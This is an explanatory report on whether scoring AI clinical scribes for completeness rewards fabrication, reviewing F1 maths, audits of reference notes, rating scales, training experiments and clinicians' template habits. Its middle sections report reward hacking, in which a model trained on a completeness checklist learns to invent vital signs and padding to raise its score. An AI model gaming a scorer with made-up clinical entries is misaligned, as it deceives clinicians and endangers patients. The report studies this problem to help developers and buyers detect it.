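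Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the equivalent rule for software that assigns labels. If the software's probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by accepting every label whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5, and it falls as performance gets worse. If a scribe's best achievable F1 is 0.9, a guess needs a 45% chance of being correct to be worth including, but if it is 0.5, the guess needs only a 25% chance. Weaker scribes therefore have more to gain from guessing.

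Lipton and colleagues also considered software with no information about which labels are correct. It gets the highest expected F1 by assigning every label. Suppose a template lists 20 normal findings, the answer key contains five of them, and the scribe has no information about which five. Writing five at random gives an expected F1 of 0.25, while writing all 20 gives 0.40.

These results apply only roughly to clinical notes, because DocLens does not require entries and facts to match one to one. It counts matches separately for recall and precision, so repetition can raise a note's score. If Note B repeated six of its supported entries and the evaluator did not remove duplicates, precision would rise to 0.80 and F1 to 0.85, even though the note would contain no new information and would still have the same six unfounded entries.

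The ranking of the two notes also depends on giving precision and recall equal weight. Under F0.5, a variant that gives more weight to precision, Note A scores 0.88 and Note B scores 0.78. A guess added to Note A would then need about a 71% chance of matching to raise the expected score. A developer who thinks an invented finding does more harm than a missing one could use F0.5 instead.

### When a guess can match

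Against a transcript, a fabrication almost never matches, because an accurate list of the conversation's facts cannot contain it. Adding one lowers F1.

F1 against a transcript offers a scribe little reward for inventing things, with some exceptions. If the scribe worked from a noisy recording and the evaluator has a clean transcript, the scribe may correctly guess a word that was inaudible in the recording. A lenient evaluator can also accept an inference that nobody stated, which raises precision but not recall. A scribe that captures many more facts can also score higher despite some inventions, as Note B illustrates.

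A reference note gives an AI scribe more chances to match entries by guessing. If the clinician who saw the patient wrote the note, it may contain findings that nobody said aloud, as the rehabilitation therapists' notes did. A scribe with only the audio could match these findings only by guessing. Other entries may have come from habit or a template, and these are easier to guess because the same phrases appear in so many notes.

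Examples of such phrases come from the making of ACI-Bench, a widely used public set of 207 role-played consultations. Yim, Fu and colleagues (*ACI-BENCH*, 2023) started with notes made for marketing demonstrations. An automatic system had drafted them, experts had rewritten them, and someone had added imaginary patient data to make them look realistic. Four annotators then marked text that had no basis in the conversation, including a description of a patient as "well-developed, well-nourished", denials of ear pain and hearing loss, a blood pressure reading, and the sentence "All questions were answered."

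The team, from Microsoft, Nuance and the University of Washington, removed most of this text. They left some unsupported details, such as "type II" after "diabetes", where deleting them would have damaged the note. Before the clean-up, a scribe could have raised its recall and precision by reproducing the stock phrases. An organisation that uses its own clinicians' notes as references would have the same problem unless it cleaned them too.

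The ACI-Bench notes were still not fully accurate after cleaning. Fox and colleagues used a language model to compare reference notes with their transcripts in ACI-Bench and in PriMock57, a set of mock British primary care consultations with actors as patients. They audited the notes that passed their data checks, which were 53 of the 57 PriMock57 notes and 45 of the 48 sampled ACI-Bench notes. Every audited note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how the patient is understood or managed.

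| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Missing facts (material) | 310 | 185 |
| Errors (material) | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statements (material) | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty (material) | 57 | 36 |

In one example of the last type, a clinician said "I think you've got a little contusion", which became a definite diagnosis in the note. The audit found problems in all 98 notes, partly because the rubric was strict and a single model was the auditor. PriMock57's notes are also short case summaries by design, which inflates the count of missing facts.

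Clinicians found similar problems when Gupta and colleagues had them review 40 ACI-Bench notes sentence by sentence. All 40 left out at least one fact they should have included, and 32 contained hallucinations, which appeared in 102 of the 1,878 sentences (5.4%). In one note, the patient had come in with right arm pain, but the examination described the left wrist. A scribe that recorded the correct side would lose points when scored against that reference note.

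The figure of 102 is somewhat uncertain because the clinicians marked only 44 sentences at first. An adjudicator who could see a language model's answers added the rest after reviewing where the model and the clinicians disagreed. The two audits may also share some notes. However, they used different methods, and both found omissions in nearly every note, along with a smaller number of unsupported statements.

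When a reference leaves out something the patient said, a scribe that includes it scores lower on precision, which discourages completeness. These omissions make up more than half of the material discrepancies in both datasets. Unsupported statements in the reference have the opposite effect and reward guessing. Fox and colleagues found about three of these per note in PriMock57 and four in ACI-Bench, including minor ones.

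Neither team measured how often a scribe's guesses match these statements. For guessing to raise its score, a scribe with an F1 of 0.75 would need to be right more than 37.5% of the time, which seems plausible for "no acute distress" and very unlikely for a specific blood pressure. So there is an incentive to guess, but probably only for stock phrases, and its size is unknown.

### Template coverage

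Template coverage is the share of a note's expected headings or fields that contain text. The score doesn't depend on what happened in the visit, so any text added under an empty heading raises it. In the cough visit, the doctor asked about fever, wheeze and breathlessness, which cover two of the 14 systems in a review of systems. An accurate review would therefore score 14%, while one that added invented denials of symptoms in the other 12 systems would score 100%.

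Few researchers use a score this crude, but some published instruments have a similar effect. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a trial involving medical students' notes, used a scale called QNOTE, which divides a note into 12 elements, including family history, review of systems, physical findings and follow-up. Raters give each element 100 points if it is fully acceptable, 50 if it is partially acceptable, and 0 if it is "unacceptable or missing". They may give 0 to an obviously false entry, but they may also give 0 to an element left blank because the visit did not cover it. A rater who does not know what happened in the visit could give full marks to a plausible invention.

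Checklists for language models can work the same way. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) scores a note's assessment and plan by the share of yes-or-no questions the note passes. The team, most of whom worked for the scribe vendor Abridge, drew on clinicians' feedback from about 22,000 visits. To keep scores comparable, they allowed only questions that apply to every visit, with no "not applicable" option.

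Their baseline checklist, which a language model wrote without seeing the feedback, illustrates the risk. It includes questions on whether the note documents patient education and whether it documents that the patient understood and agreed with the plan. If the woman with the cough left without saying whether she understood or agreed, an accurate note would fail the second question, and adding "patient understands and agrees with the plan" would make it pass. Yim's annotators marked almost the same sentence as unsupported when they cleaned the ACI-Bench notes. An evaluator with the transcript could refuse to give credit for the added sentence, but the question only requires that the documentation be there.

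The final checklist, which has 25 questions based on the feedback, is better at detecting text that does not belong. Its score fell when the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, such as ones from other notes. However, a sentence about another patient is easier to spot than a made-up normal finding that fits the visit, so this test does not show how well the checklist detects plausible fabrications. Zhou and colleagues say that the checklists are for assessing quality, not optimising billing, and that preventing misuse would take further audits.

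### Ratings of thoroughness and the PDQI-9

The fourth approach is to ask a clinician how thorough the note is. Studies of AI scribes often use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which was developed before AI scribes existed. A rater scores the note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, for a total between 9 and 45: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent.

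This scale defines a thorough note as one that is complete and covers every issue that matters to the patient, and an accurate note as one that is free of incorrect information. The total is the sum of the nine scores, so an extra point for thoroughness cancels out a lost point for accuracy.

Raters often disagree about individual notes. At an Australian emergency department, pairs of staff used the PDQI-9 to score 217 notes, about half of them written by human scribes. The paired totals were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.07), and one note received 18 from one rater and 41 from the other. The raters were untrained in the scale and spent only about three minutes on each note, so better preparation might have helped. But training would not enable someone who had missed the consultation to know whether the note was true, which is why one rater gave every note 4 for accuracy.

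Agreement was also weak in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, where pairs of resident doctors rated AI summaries of 31 calls on eight PDQI qualities. They gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. Kappa can be low despite frequent matches when raters use only a few points on the scale, because they will then often agree by chance.

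Two evaluations used versions of the scale to compare AI notes with clinicians' notes of the same visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) studied outpatient clinics at an Australian hospital service. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) tested Suki's scribe in five specialties.

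| | Memon and colleagues | Palm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paired notes | 18 | 97 |
| Who wrote the human notes | The clinicians who saw the patients | Specialists working from recordings |
| Who rated the notes | One senior clinician on the project team | Two specialty reviewers per note, who were not told its origin |
| Thoroughness (AI minus human) | +0.61 | +0.43 |
| Accuracy (AI minus human) | −0.17 | −0.15 |
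| Succinctness (AI minus human) | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| Authors' ties | Employees of the hospital service running the trial | Include staff of Suki, the vendor |

In both studies the AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and lower on accuracy. The Australian result is weak evidence of lower accuracy, because the accuracy gap totals only three points on the rating scale across all 18 notes, compared with 11 for thoroughness, and a single rater from the project team assigned the scores. However, that rater could check the notes against a transcript of each appointment.

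Palm and colleagues used the stronger study design. In 388 assessments, their reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the reference notes written by specialist physicians, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The physicians had not treated these patients and worked from the same recordings as the software, so unspoken knowledge from the visit cannot explain their 20%, and even specialists' reference notes can contain unfounded entries.

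The reviewers reported only whether any inaccuracies in the note came from hallucinated content, so both percentages may leave out unfounded entries that seemed true.

The study is also a limited guide to current products, since its visits date from October 2024. The team used only recordings without identifying details, which ruled out most of the 930 visits they screened. A single physician in each specialty wrote the comparison notes, so that person's habits could affect the result. The AI also differed from the physicians in many ways besides thoroughness, so the comparison cannot show that thoroughness caused the additional hallucinations in the fuller notes.

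Palm's reviewers appear to agree better than the raters in the emergency department. The study's agreement index, which compares the spread of scores with what random scoring would produce, was above 0.7 for every quality in three of the five specialties. The team calls that high, but two reviewers who give a note 4 and 5 would reach about 0.75, and their one-point disagreement is larger than the biggest average difference between the AI and physician notes (0.67 points). Averaging over 97 visits can still reveal small differences between groups, but one reviewer's score is weak evidence of a single note's quality.

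Clinicians do not always find AI notes thorough. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 82 respondents gave thoroughness the lowest average rating of any quality, at 3.4 out of 5, and succinctness the highest. The 30 physicians and psychologists in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* also rated thoroughness lowest, at 3.9. These ratings did not compare AI notes with clinicians' own, so they do not contradict the two paired studies. But they suggest that the advantage those studies found depends on the product, the setting and what the clinician expected to see.

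Overall approval is an even less reliable guide to whether a note is supported by the visit. Palm's reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, despite flagging more hallucinations in the AI notes. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.15 between clinicians' star ratings and defects in 1,446 notes from Suki's product. A language model counted the defects, so the exact rates are uncertain. By its count, even five-star notes left out about 21% of the facts from the visit, and about 6% of their sentences had no support.

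## Whether optimising for completeness produces fabrication

The argument that completeness pressure causes fabrication has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train or prompt AI scribes for coverage, or buyers choose them for it.
2. The score they use takes away less for an unfounded entry than it gives for a filled gap.
3. The language model can write plausible text to fill a gap.
4. Therefore, the harder a developer optimises a scribe against the score, the more unfounded entries its notes will contain.

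The third premise is easy to accept. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) reports that language models sometimes made up names and dates when rewriting hospital records from which these had been removed. Whether the second premise holds depends on the score used. Template coverage does not penalise fabricated content, whereas F1 against a transcript usually does.

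The conclusion could still be false if all three premises were true. A scribe that leaves out a third of the relevant facts can raise its score by including more of them, and training might mostly push it in that direction. Training also reinforces only what a model already writes, so fabrications have to appear in some drafts before the score can reward them. A few experiments have now tested whether models raise their scores by including more of the relevant facts or by inventing some.

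### Training on a completeness checklist

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The two lead researchers did the work as interns at Abridge, the scribe vendor. Their scorer was a language model prompted to audit documentation. It gave each note 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine elements, including vital signs, the review of systems and the physical examination, depending on how fully the note documented that element. The auditor had the transcript for context, but its instructions did not tell it to check whether the note was accurate.

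In one consultation, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs "look completely normal". The draft note gives a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. The auditor scored this note 18 out of 18. A stronger model checked it against the transcript and counted six invented values and 12 unsupported claims.

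The researchers then trained a writer model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the auditor's scores. They prompted it to include only information stated in the encounter. The share of its notes containing three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.81% before training to 22.12% after. Each percentage is based on 1,600 notes. The stronger model's overall rating of the notes fell from 12.36 to 10.25 out of 18.

The paper's simplified model of training helps to explain such a large jump. Training multiplies the probability of each possible note by a factor that grows with the note's score:

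- New probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring notes. If inventing vital signs adds γ to a note's score and nothing else differs, training multiplies the odds of such a note by e^(βγ). In this experiment the odds rose about 35-fold, from roughly 1:122 to roughly 1:3.5. The writer already invented vital signs occasionally before training, and training made this common.

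In the same experiment, most of the fabrication had a cause other than completeness training. By the stronger model's strict standard, 71.9% of the notes already contained some substantive fabrication before training, and 90.3% did afterwards.

Developers often check an automated scorer against expert judgement before they train on it, so the researchers tested whether such a check would have caught the problem. They showed an editing model eight notes, each with the auditor's scores and a stricter grader's verdict, and told it to rewrite the checklist to fix any disagreements. In one condition, the notes were ordinary drafts. In the other, the researchers trained a copy of the writer on the uncorrected checklist and sampled its notes, giving extra weight to those it rarely wrote. They call this method envelope sampling and prove that it minimises an upper bound on the quality lost in training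 if true quality stays close to the auditor's score, an assumption developers usually cannot verify.

The main version of this test used newer models, with Qwen3-4B as the writer, and repeated the training three times.

| Checklist used for training | Training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness (original checklist, 0 to 1) | Quality (stricter grader, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
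| None | 0 | 1.6% | 0.830 | 0.651 |
| Corrected from ordinary drafts | 32 | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| Corrected from ordinary drafts | 64 | 15.1% | 0.860 | 0.589 |
| Corrected from ordinary drafts | 128 | 19.8% | 0.875 | 0.563 |
| Corrected from envelope samples | 128 | 1.0% | 0.852 | 0.658 |

Ordinary drafts were a poor basis for the correction because the problem was rare in them. If 1.6% of drafts have several invented vital signs, a batch of eight will include at least one such draft only about 12% of the time. The copy trained on the flawed checklist produced such notes far more often, and weighting its rare notes more heavily was unnecessary here. When the researchers labelled the copy's own notes without this weighting, one of 192 final notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with four for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary drafts. A developer could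 therefore do much the same by running a trial round of training and having experts read the resulting notes.

The corrected checklists from one of the three runs bear closely on the second premise. The version based on ordinary drafts already included a warning that "vitals normal" does not justify individual figures, but it usually only capped the score for a section with an unsupported claim at 1, while a section left blank scored 0. In a visit where nobody mentioned vital signs, an invented set could still earn a point that a blank could not. The version based on envelope samples gave 0 to any fabricated set of numbers, so inventing vital signs gained nothing over leaving them out. It also prohibited inferring facts from normality, templates or usual practice. The two checklists differed in other ways too, so the cap may not explain the whole gap between them, but the argument implies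 that this kind of difference would matter.

This is good evidence that a badly designed completeness score can cause fabrication, since the writer, the consultations and the training method stayed the same while the checklist changed. The size of the effect is much less certain. The main test used only 16 consultations for evaluation, and the 95% interval around the 19.8% runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. Language models, not physicians, identified the fabrications. The headline count covers only numerical vital signs, which are easy to recognise as inventions. The rate had not risen at all after 32 updates, so a developer who trained only briefly might have seen nothing wrong.

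### Training on precision and recall together

The best counter-evidence comes from Oracle Health AI, where Jhaveri and colleagues trained a model on F1 measured against the dialogue. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several notes on the same visit with one another:

1. GPT-4o reads each dialogue once and lists the facts in it. The program saves the list for reuse.
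2. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B, writes three notes from one dialogue.
3. GPT-4o splits each note into single claims, and the scorer calculates the reward, which is F1 times ten.
4. The program subtracts the average reward of the three notes from each note's own reward. If the notes earn 7.0, 7.5 and 8.6, the average is 7.7 and the differences are −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9.
5. The program adjusts the model so that the third note becomes more likely and the first two less likely, with the largest push for the notes furthest from the average. It then moves on to another dialogue.

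For a dialogue x with k notes, the training maximises

- (1/k) × Σ log π(noteⱼ | x) × (rⱼ − r̄)

where π is the probability the model gives to a note, rⱼ is the note's reward and r̄ is the group average. A note with an invented finding therefore gains ground only if it scores better than the other notes on the same visit, as it still could if it captured many more real facts.

The team trained the model on about 800 dialogues for up to three passes. A variant that set the reward to zero whenever F1 fell below 0.6 reached nearly the same scores in two passes. The team tested the model on about 200 other dialogues from the same collection and on ACI-Bench, which it had not used in training.

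| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Same collection, after training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench, before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench, after training | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |

Both precision and recall rose, so the notes became more complete while the share of unsupported claims fell, from 15.6% to 10.1% on the first test and from 11.4% to 9.2% on ACI-Bench. The number of unsupported claims could still have risen if the notes grew much longer. On ACI-Bench, the notes would have needed about 24% more claims just to keep that number level. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5, used as a second judge, preferred the trained model's notes for brevity more often than the original model's.

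This result contradicts any general claim that optimising for completeness leads to fabrication. But it fits the narrower argument, because the second premise mostly fails for this reward. At the starting F1 of 0.73, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 37% chance of matching, and a finding that nobody mentioned has almost no chance of matching a list of facts taken from the dialogue. The model could also raise its score without fabricating, since its notes were missing about a third of the listed facts.

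It is harder to tell how much the notes improved, because the same kind of scorer supplied both the reward and the main test. If GPT-4o tends to accept a certain type of unsupported claim, training can make that type more common, and the test will score the change as an improvement. Dandapanthula and colleagues' auditor had this weakness, and its scores kept rising as the notes got worse. No clinician checked the notes, but the GPT-5 comparison is a partial safeguard. GPT-5 found fewer hallucinations and fewer omissions in the trained model's notes, especially omissions from the Subjective and Plan sections. When asked which note was more factual, however, it chose the two models about equally often, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the qualities on which GPT-5 preferred the trained model.

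The prompt may also have limited what the experiment could reveal. Throughout training and evaluation, the team told the model that a scorer would grade the note by F1, and asked it for both correct facts and full coverage of "required clinical facts and headings". The results therefore do not show what would happen if the model were asked only for coverage.

Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that developers could reweight the rewards to suit a site's preferences, for example for "billing completeness", but they did not test this. If a developer gave extra credit for billable facts and kept the full deduction for unsupported ones, notes might simply record more of the work the clinician did. If the extra credit outweighed the deduction, the reward would be closer to the checklist that produced invented vital signs. The published result cannot show how much extra credit would lead to fabrication.

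### Coverage-only rewards for medical answers

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly compared rewards with and without a precision term, though for answers to medical questions, not clinical notes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a collection of questions, each with a list of things a good answer should do. About 90% of the items in the wider collection require the answer to include something, such as a warning sign or a treatment option. The standard reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies, which is a form of recall.

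Their alternative, called FORK, splits an answer into sentences. A sentence counts towards precision only if a grading model finds it both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, FORK gives each list item one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address the item, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. It then combines precision P and recall R:

- Reward = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

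This β is a different quantity from the one in the training formula above. When it is 1, the reward is ordinary F1, and higher values give recall more weight.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length compared with untrained model | Factual correctness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | 4.90 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.77 |
| Coverage plus two general items | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 3.76 |
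| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 4.81 |

With β at 1.25, FORK's recall was 35.8%, almost the same as the coverage-only model's, and its answers were about 2.1 times shorter. Its precision was 49.0%. The gain in coverage therefore did not require most of the extra text.

Some of that text was padding. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the coverage-only model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered again several times. Padding can also introduce errors. In a parallel test on science questions, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force, then added an unnecessary verification step that wrongly described the force field as conservative. This resembles a scribe adding a full physical examination to a note that was already adequate.

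Ryu and colleagues measured whether answers were medically correct. They could not measure the kind of fabrication that matters in a clinical note, because there was no consultation to misreport. Their precision figure counts against unnecessary sentences as well as wrong ones, so its fall from 46.6% to 25.5% could come largely from repetition. The separate rating of factual correctness is more relevant, and it fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale, though the rating is GPT-5.4's judgment of accuracy. Together with the invented vital signs, that fall makes it less likely that the effect of coverage-only rewards is peculiar to one checklist.

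The third row of the table suggests that adding accuracy items to a checklist may not fix it. The two added items required the answer to be correct and to contain nothing unnecessary, yet precision barely improved and factual correctness did not improve. An answer that failed both items could still earn the points for all the others. Under FORK, low precision lowers the whole reward, so extra coverage cannot fully make up for it.

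### Reducing omissions without training

Developers can also make notes more complete by changing how the model receives its material or what the prompt asks for. These changes don't train the model on a reward, but a developer who keeps whichever version scores best is still optimising.

Liu and colleagues tried this with long hospital notes. Small language models lost many details when they rewrote a whole note at once, so the researchers had them rewrite each note in separate chunks of about 150 words. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 to break a sample of the notes into single facts and compare the rewritten versions with the originals. The last column below is an estimate from their averages.

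| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Facts per note | Unsupported facts per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole long notes | 0.309 | 0.904 | 0.460 | 101 | about 10 |
| Llama, by chunk | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.830 | 297 | about 39 |
| Mistral, whole long notes | 0.719 | 0.959 | 0.822 | 186 | about 8 |
| Mistral, by chunk | 0.779 | 0.938 | 0.851 | 251 | about 16 |

Llama's recall rose sharply and its precision fell by less than four percentage points, but its notes were nearly three times as dense with facts, so the number of unsupported facts roughly quadrupled. About 85% of the additional facts were supported. Someone using the notes to train other software might welcome the extra recall despite the added errors, while a clinician who had to find 39 wrong statements in a record might not. F1 rises steeply for both uses, so a developer who used it to choose between the two versions would pick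 the one with more unsupported facts.

Liu and colleagues attribute many of the new errors to missing context. A chunk may refer to something explained elsewhere in the note, and without that explanation the model writes something plausible instead. The most common type of error was misreading the clinical context, so many of the unsupported facts are probably distortions rather than fabrications. An AI scribe similarly lacks context when a clinician examines a patient without speaking. However, the models in this study were rewriting finished notes, and the fact-check covered only a small sample, so the numbers do not apply to scribes.

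Prompt changes have given a more encouraging result. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports on GPT-4 notes from 18 experiments, each covering 25 mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Nearly all of the team worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe.

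One study found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages are hard to compare because their denominators differ, but the counts come to about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note. Hallucinations were more often serious, with 44% able to change a patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected, compared with 17% of omissions. Examples in the study's *Supplementary materials* include an urgent referral to an emergency department that no one had mentioned, and "no stiffness or loss of motion in joints" for a patient who had discussed only their neck.

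If completeness always came at the expense of accuracy, prompts that reduced omissions would have increased hallucinations. Mostly they did not.

| Prompt (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (Experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and style (Experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note (Experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |

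The revised prompt told the model to include more detail, including every important negative finding that the clinician had elicited. It also allowed the model to omit a section that the visit had not covered, or to mark the status of a problem as "unknown". These options may be why asking for more detail did no visible harm, but several instructions changed at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. In a separate series of prompts for structured records, major omissions fell from 61 to zero and total hallucinations fell from four to three.

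Asking the model to list the facts before writing the note was supposed to improve precision, but it made the results worse. That experiment produced 54 major and minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total across all 18 experiments. The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% therefore depends heavily on which experiments the team ran.

Two comparisons do fit a trade-off between omissions and hallucinations. The product's revised prompt produced fewer omissions than the original but slightly more hallucinations, though most of the additional ones were minor. Clinicians writing notes from the same kind of transcript omitted less than GPT-4 did with the revised prompt, but had slightly more major hallucinations. The counts are so small that either difference could be due to chance. Another new method, which filled in a customisable template, increased both major hallucinations and minor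 omissions, which does not support a trade-off.

The team refined its prompts by repeatedly testing them on only 25 consultations at a time, so the best prompts may look better than they would on new visits. TORTUS points out that the study used the early 2024 version of GPT-4 and that later models probably make fewer errors. However, 1.47% is already the lowest published hallucination rate cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, and the highest is 61.6%. Much of that spread must come from differences in what the studies summarised and what they counted.

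Hossain and colleagues targeted omissions more deliberately, tying every addition to a quotation. Their software first builds a knowledge graph from the transcript, in effect a list of clinical concepts with the turns of conversation that mention them. It then finds the concepts that do not appear in a finished draft in the same or similar words. A language model receives the draft, along with each missing concept and up to two turns that mention it. The model must add a short sentence for every concept that the quoted turns support, and may not return the note unchanged. The team explains that a gentler instruction tends to produce a note almost identical to the draft.

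Recall rose in every condition the team tested, by up to 5.59 percentage points when they compared medical concepts and up to 7.08 when they compared single claims. Some of the gain in concept recall may come from wording, because the model was instructed to name each concept explicitly, which the researchers note makes concepts easier to detect with a concept-based score.

The model is instructed to add something for every gap, but only what a quotation supports, which removes much of the incentive to write filler. Inventing a blood pressure, for example, would break the instructions. The remaining risk is distortion, because the quoted turns are the first two that mention a concept, and the model may see a proposal without the doctor's later change of mind. Gains in recall don't measure how often that happens, so someone would have to check the added sentences against the full recording.

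### What vendors train for

The first premise has the least evidence. Vendors have mostly not published the training objectives for their products. Employees of Oracle and Abridge, which both sell scribes, have published training experiments, but neither experiment describes how a product on sale was made. A company that studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, may be doing so to avoid it.

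Prompts are slightly better documented. Asgari and colleagues took their first two prompts from the company's own product and published the later ones. The published prompts instruct the model to include all the relevant information, which pushes it towards completeness, and prohibit anything that is not in the transcript. The first premise therefore holds for at least one vendor's prompts, but the prohibition works against the second premise.

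An invented examination in a commercial note is therefore not evidence that the vendor trained its model for completeness. The model may have mistranscribed the recording or copied a pattern from its training notes. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' older experiment, the note-writing model invented content in most of its notes before any completeness training began. To show that completeness training was responsible, a vendor would have to release its reward or scoring rules and the fabrication rates before and after that training.

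Buyers can create the same pressure without knowing how a product was trained. If a hospital tries several scribes and keeps the one with the fullest notes, it may get a product that captures more of the conversation, like Oracle's trained model, or one that fills in vital signs nobody measured. The completeness score alone cannot distinguish them. The hospital could tell them apart by including some visits in which nobody takes a blood pressure or examines the heart, and checking what each product writes under those headings.

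## Templates, copied text and required fields

Clinicians faced empty headings long before AI scribes existed, and their record software offered quick ways to fill them. A doctor could record a normal heart examination with one click, whether or not anyone had listened to the heart. Studies of notes from that period give a human baseline for judging AI scribes.

### How record software fills a note

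A default-normal template inserts a complete set of normal examination findings, and the clinician edits whatever was abnormal. ALiEM's *Charting and coding physical exam*, a teaching post for emergency physicians, recommends developing a structured examination that works for nearly any patient and using its normal findings as the template. The text is accurate as long as the doctor performs the whole examination. If they skip the ears, the note still records normal ears unless they remember to delete the line.

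The review of systems has a similar shortcut. According to MDedge's *Whispered pectoriloquy*, clinicians who always ask about chest pain, difficulty breathing and abdominal pain can enter the negative answers with one click and then add any positive ones. Some also use a stock sentence such as "all other systems negative", which implies that they asked about every system they haven't listed. The abbreviation "PERRLA" (pupils equal, round, and reactive to light and accommodation) can also overstate what was examined. To test accommodation, the doctor watches the pupils while the patient shifts focus to something near, but clinicians often document it without testing it, according to Family Practice Notebook, an online medical reference.

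A clinician can also copy an earlier note forward and update it. If they change little or nothing, the result is a cloned note. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ describes physicians cloning whole notes "with a few clicks". Copied entries usually had support when first written, but some lose it with time. A penicillin allergy recorded on Monday is still well founded in Wednesday's note, but "lungs clear" under Wednesday's date implies a new examination. If nobody listened again, the copied entry is a distortion, whereas a template entry of normal ears is a fabrication if nobody looked at them.

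In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) argue that copying is a rational response to badly designed software. Record systems require a separate note from each author at each encounter, so a clinician who wants an important fact to stay visible has to copy it into the newest note. Copying also spreads errors, until there are too many copies to correct. Michael Barr of the American College of Physicians told CMAJ that templates are harmless for routine visits such as a sore throat, where a doctor has perhaps five questions to ask.

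Barr's defence works only if the template matches what the clinician does. The malpractice insurer NORCAL Group advises administrators to avoid systems whose templates automatically generate normal findings, and to make users tick each element they want in the record. A hurried user can still tick a box without examining anything, but has to decide about each entry.

### How much of a note its author typed

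Wrenn and colleagues (2010) studied 100 randomly selected admissions at Columbia University between June and December 2006. They aligned each note with earlier documents and counted the words that had no match. On average, 78% of the text in 1,167 sign-out notes, which doctors write for the colleague taking over, duplicated earlier text, as did 54% of the text in 303 daily progress notes. Repetition increased during a stay, and the last sign-out note was 7.3% new on average, according to *JAMIA*, a Health Imaging news report on the study.

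Other counts look much lower because they measure something different. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites a search of 167,076 progress notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that found copied text in only 9% of them. That search counted notes rather than words, and it treated text as copied only if at least 40 consecutive words matched.

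Matching text does not show how it got into a note, but some record systems now log how text was entered. Epic, a widely used system, tracks whether a user typed each character, pasted it or imported it from elsewhere in the record, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes*. Wang and colleagues used these logs to study hospital notes, and ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, summarised their results. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) used the logs to study outpatient notes at Oregon Health & Science University.

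| Average share of note text | Hospital progress notes (Wang and colleagues) | Outpatient notes in 2018 (Rule and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 18% | 29% |
| Copied | 46% | 15% |
| Imported or from a template | 36% | 56% |

In both settings, clinicians typed less than a third of the text. The material in the last row varies widely in reliability. In *How original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, a conference abstract from the hospital study, imported text includes laboratory results, which have a clear source, and ready-made template wording, which may have none.

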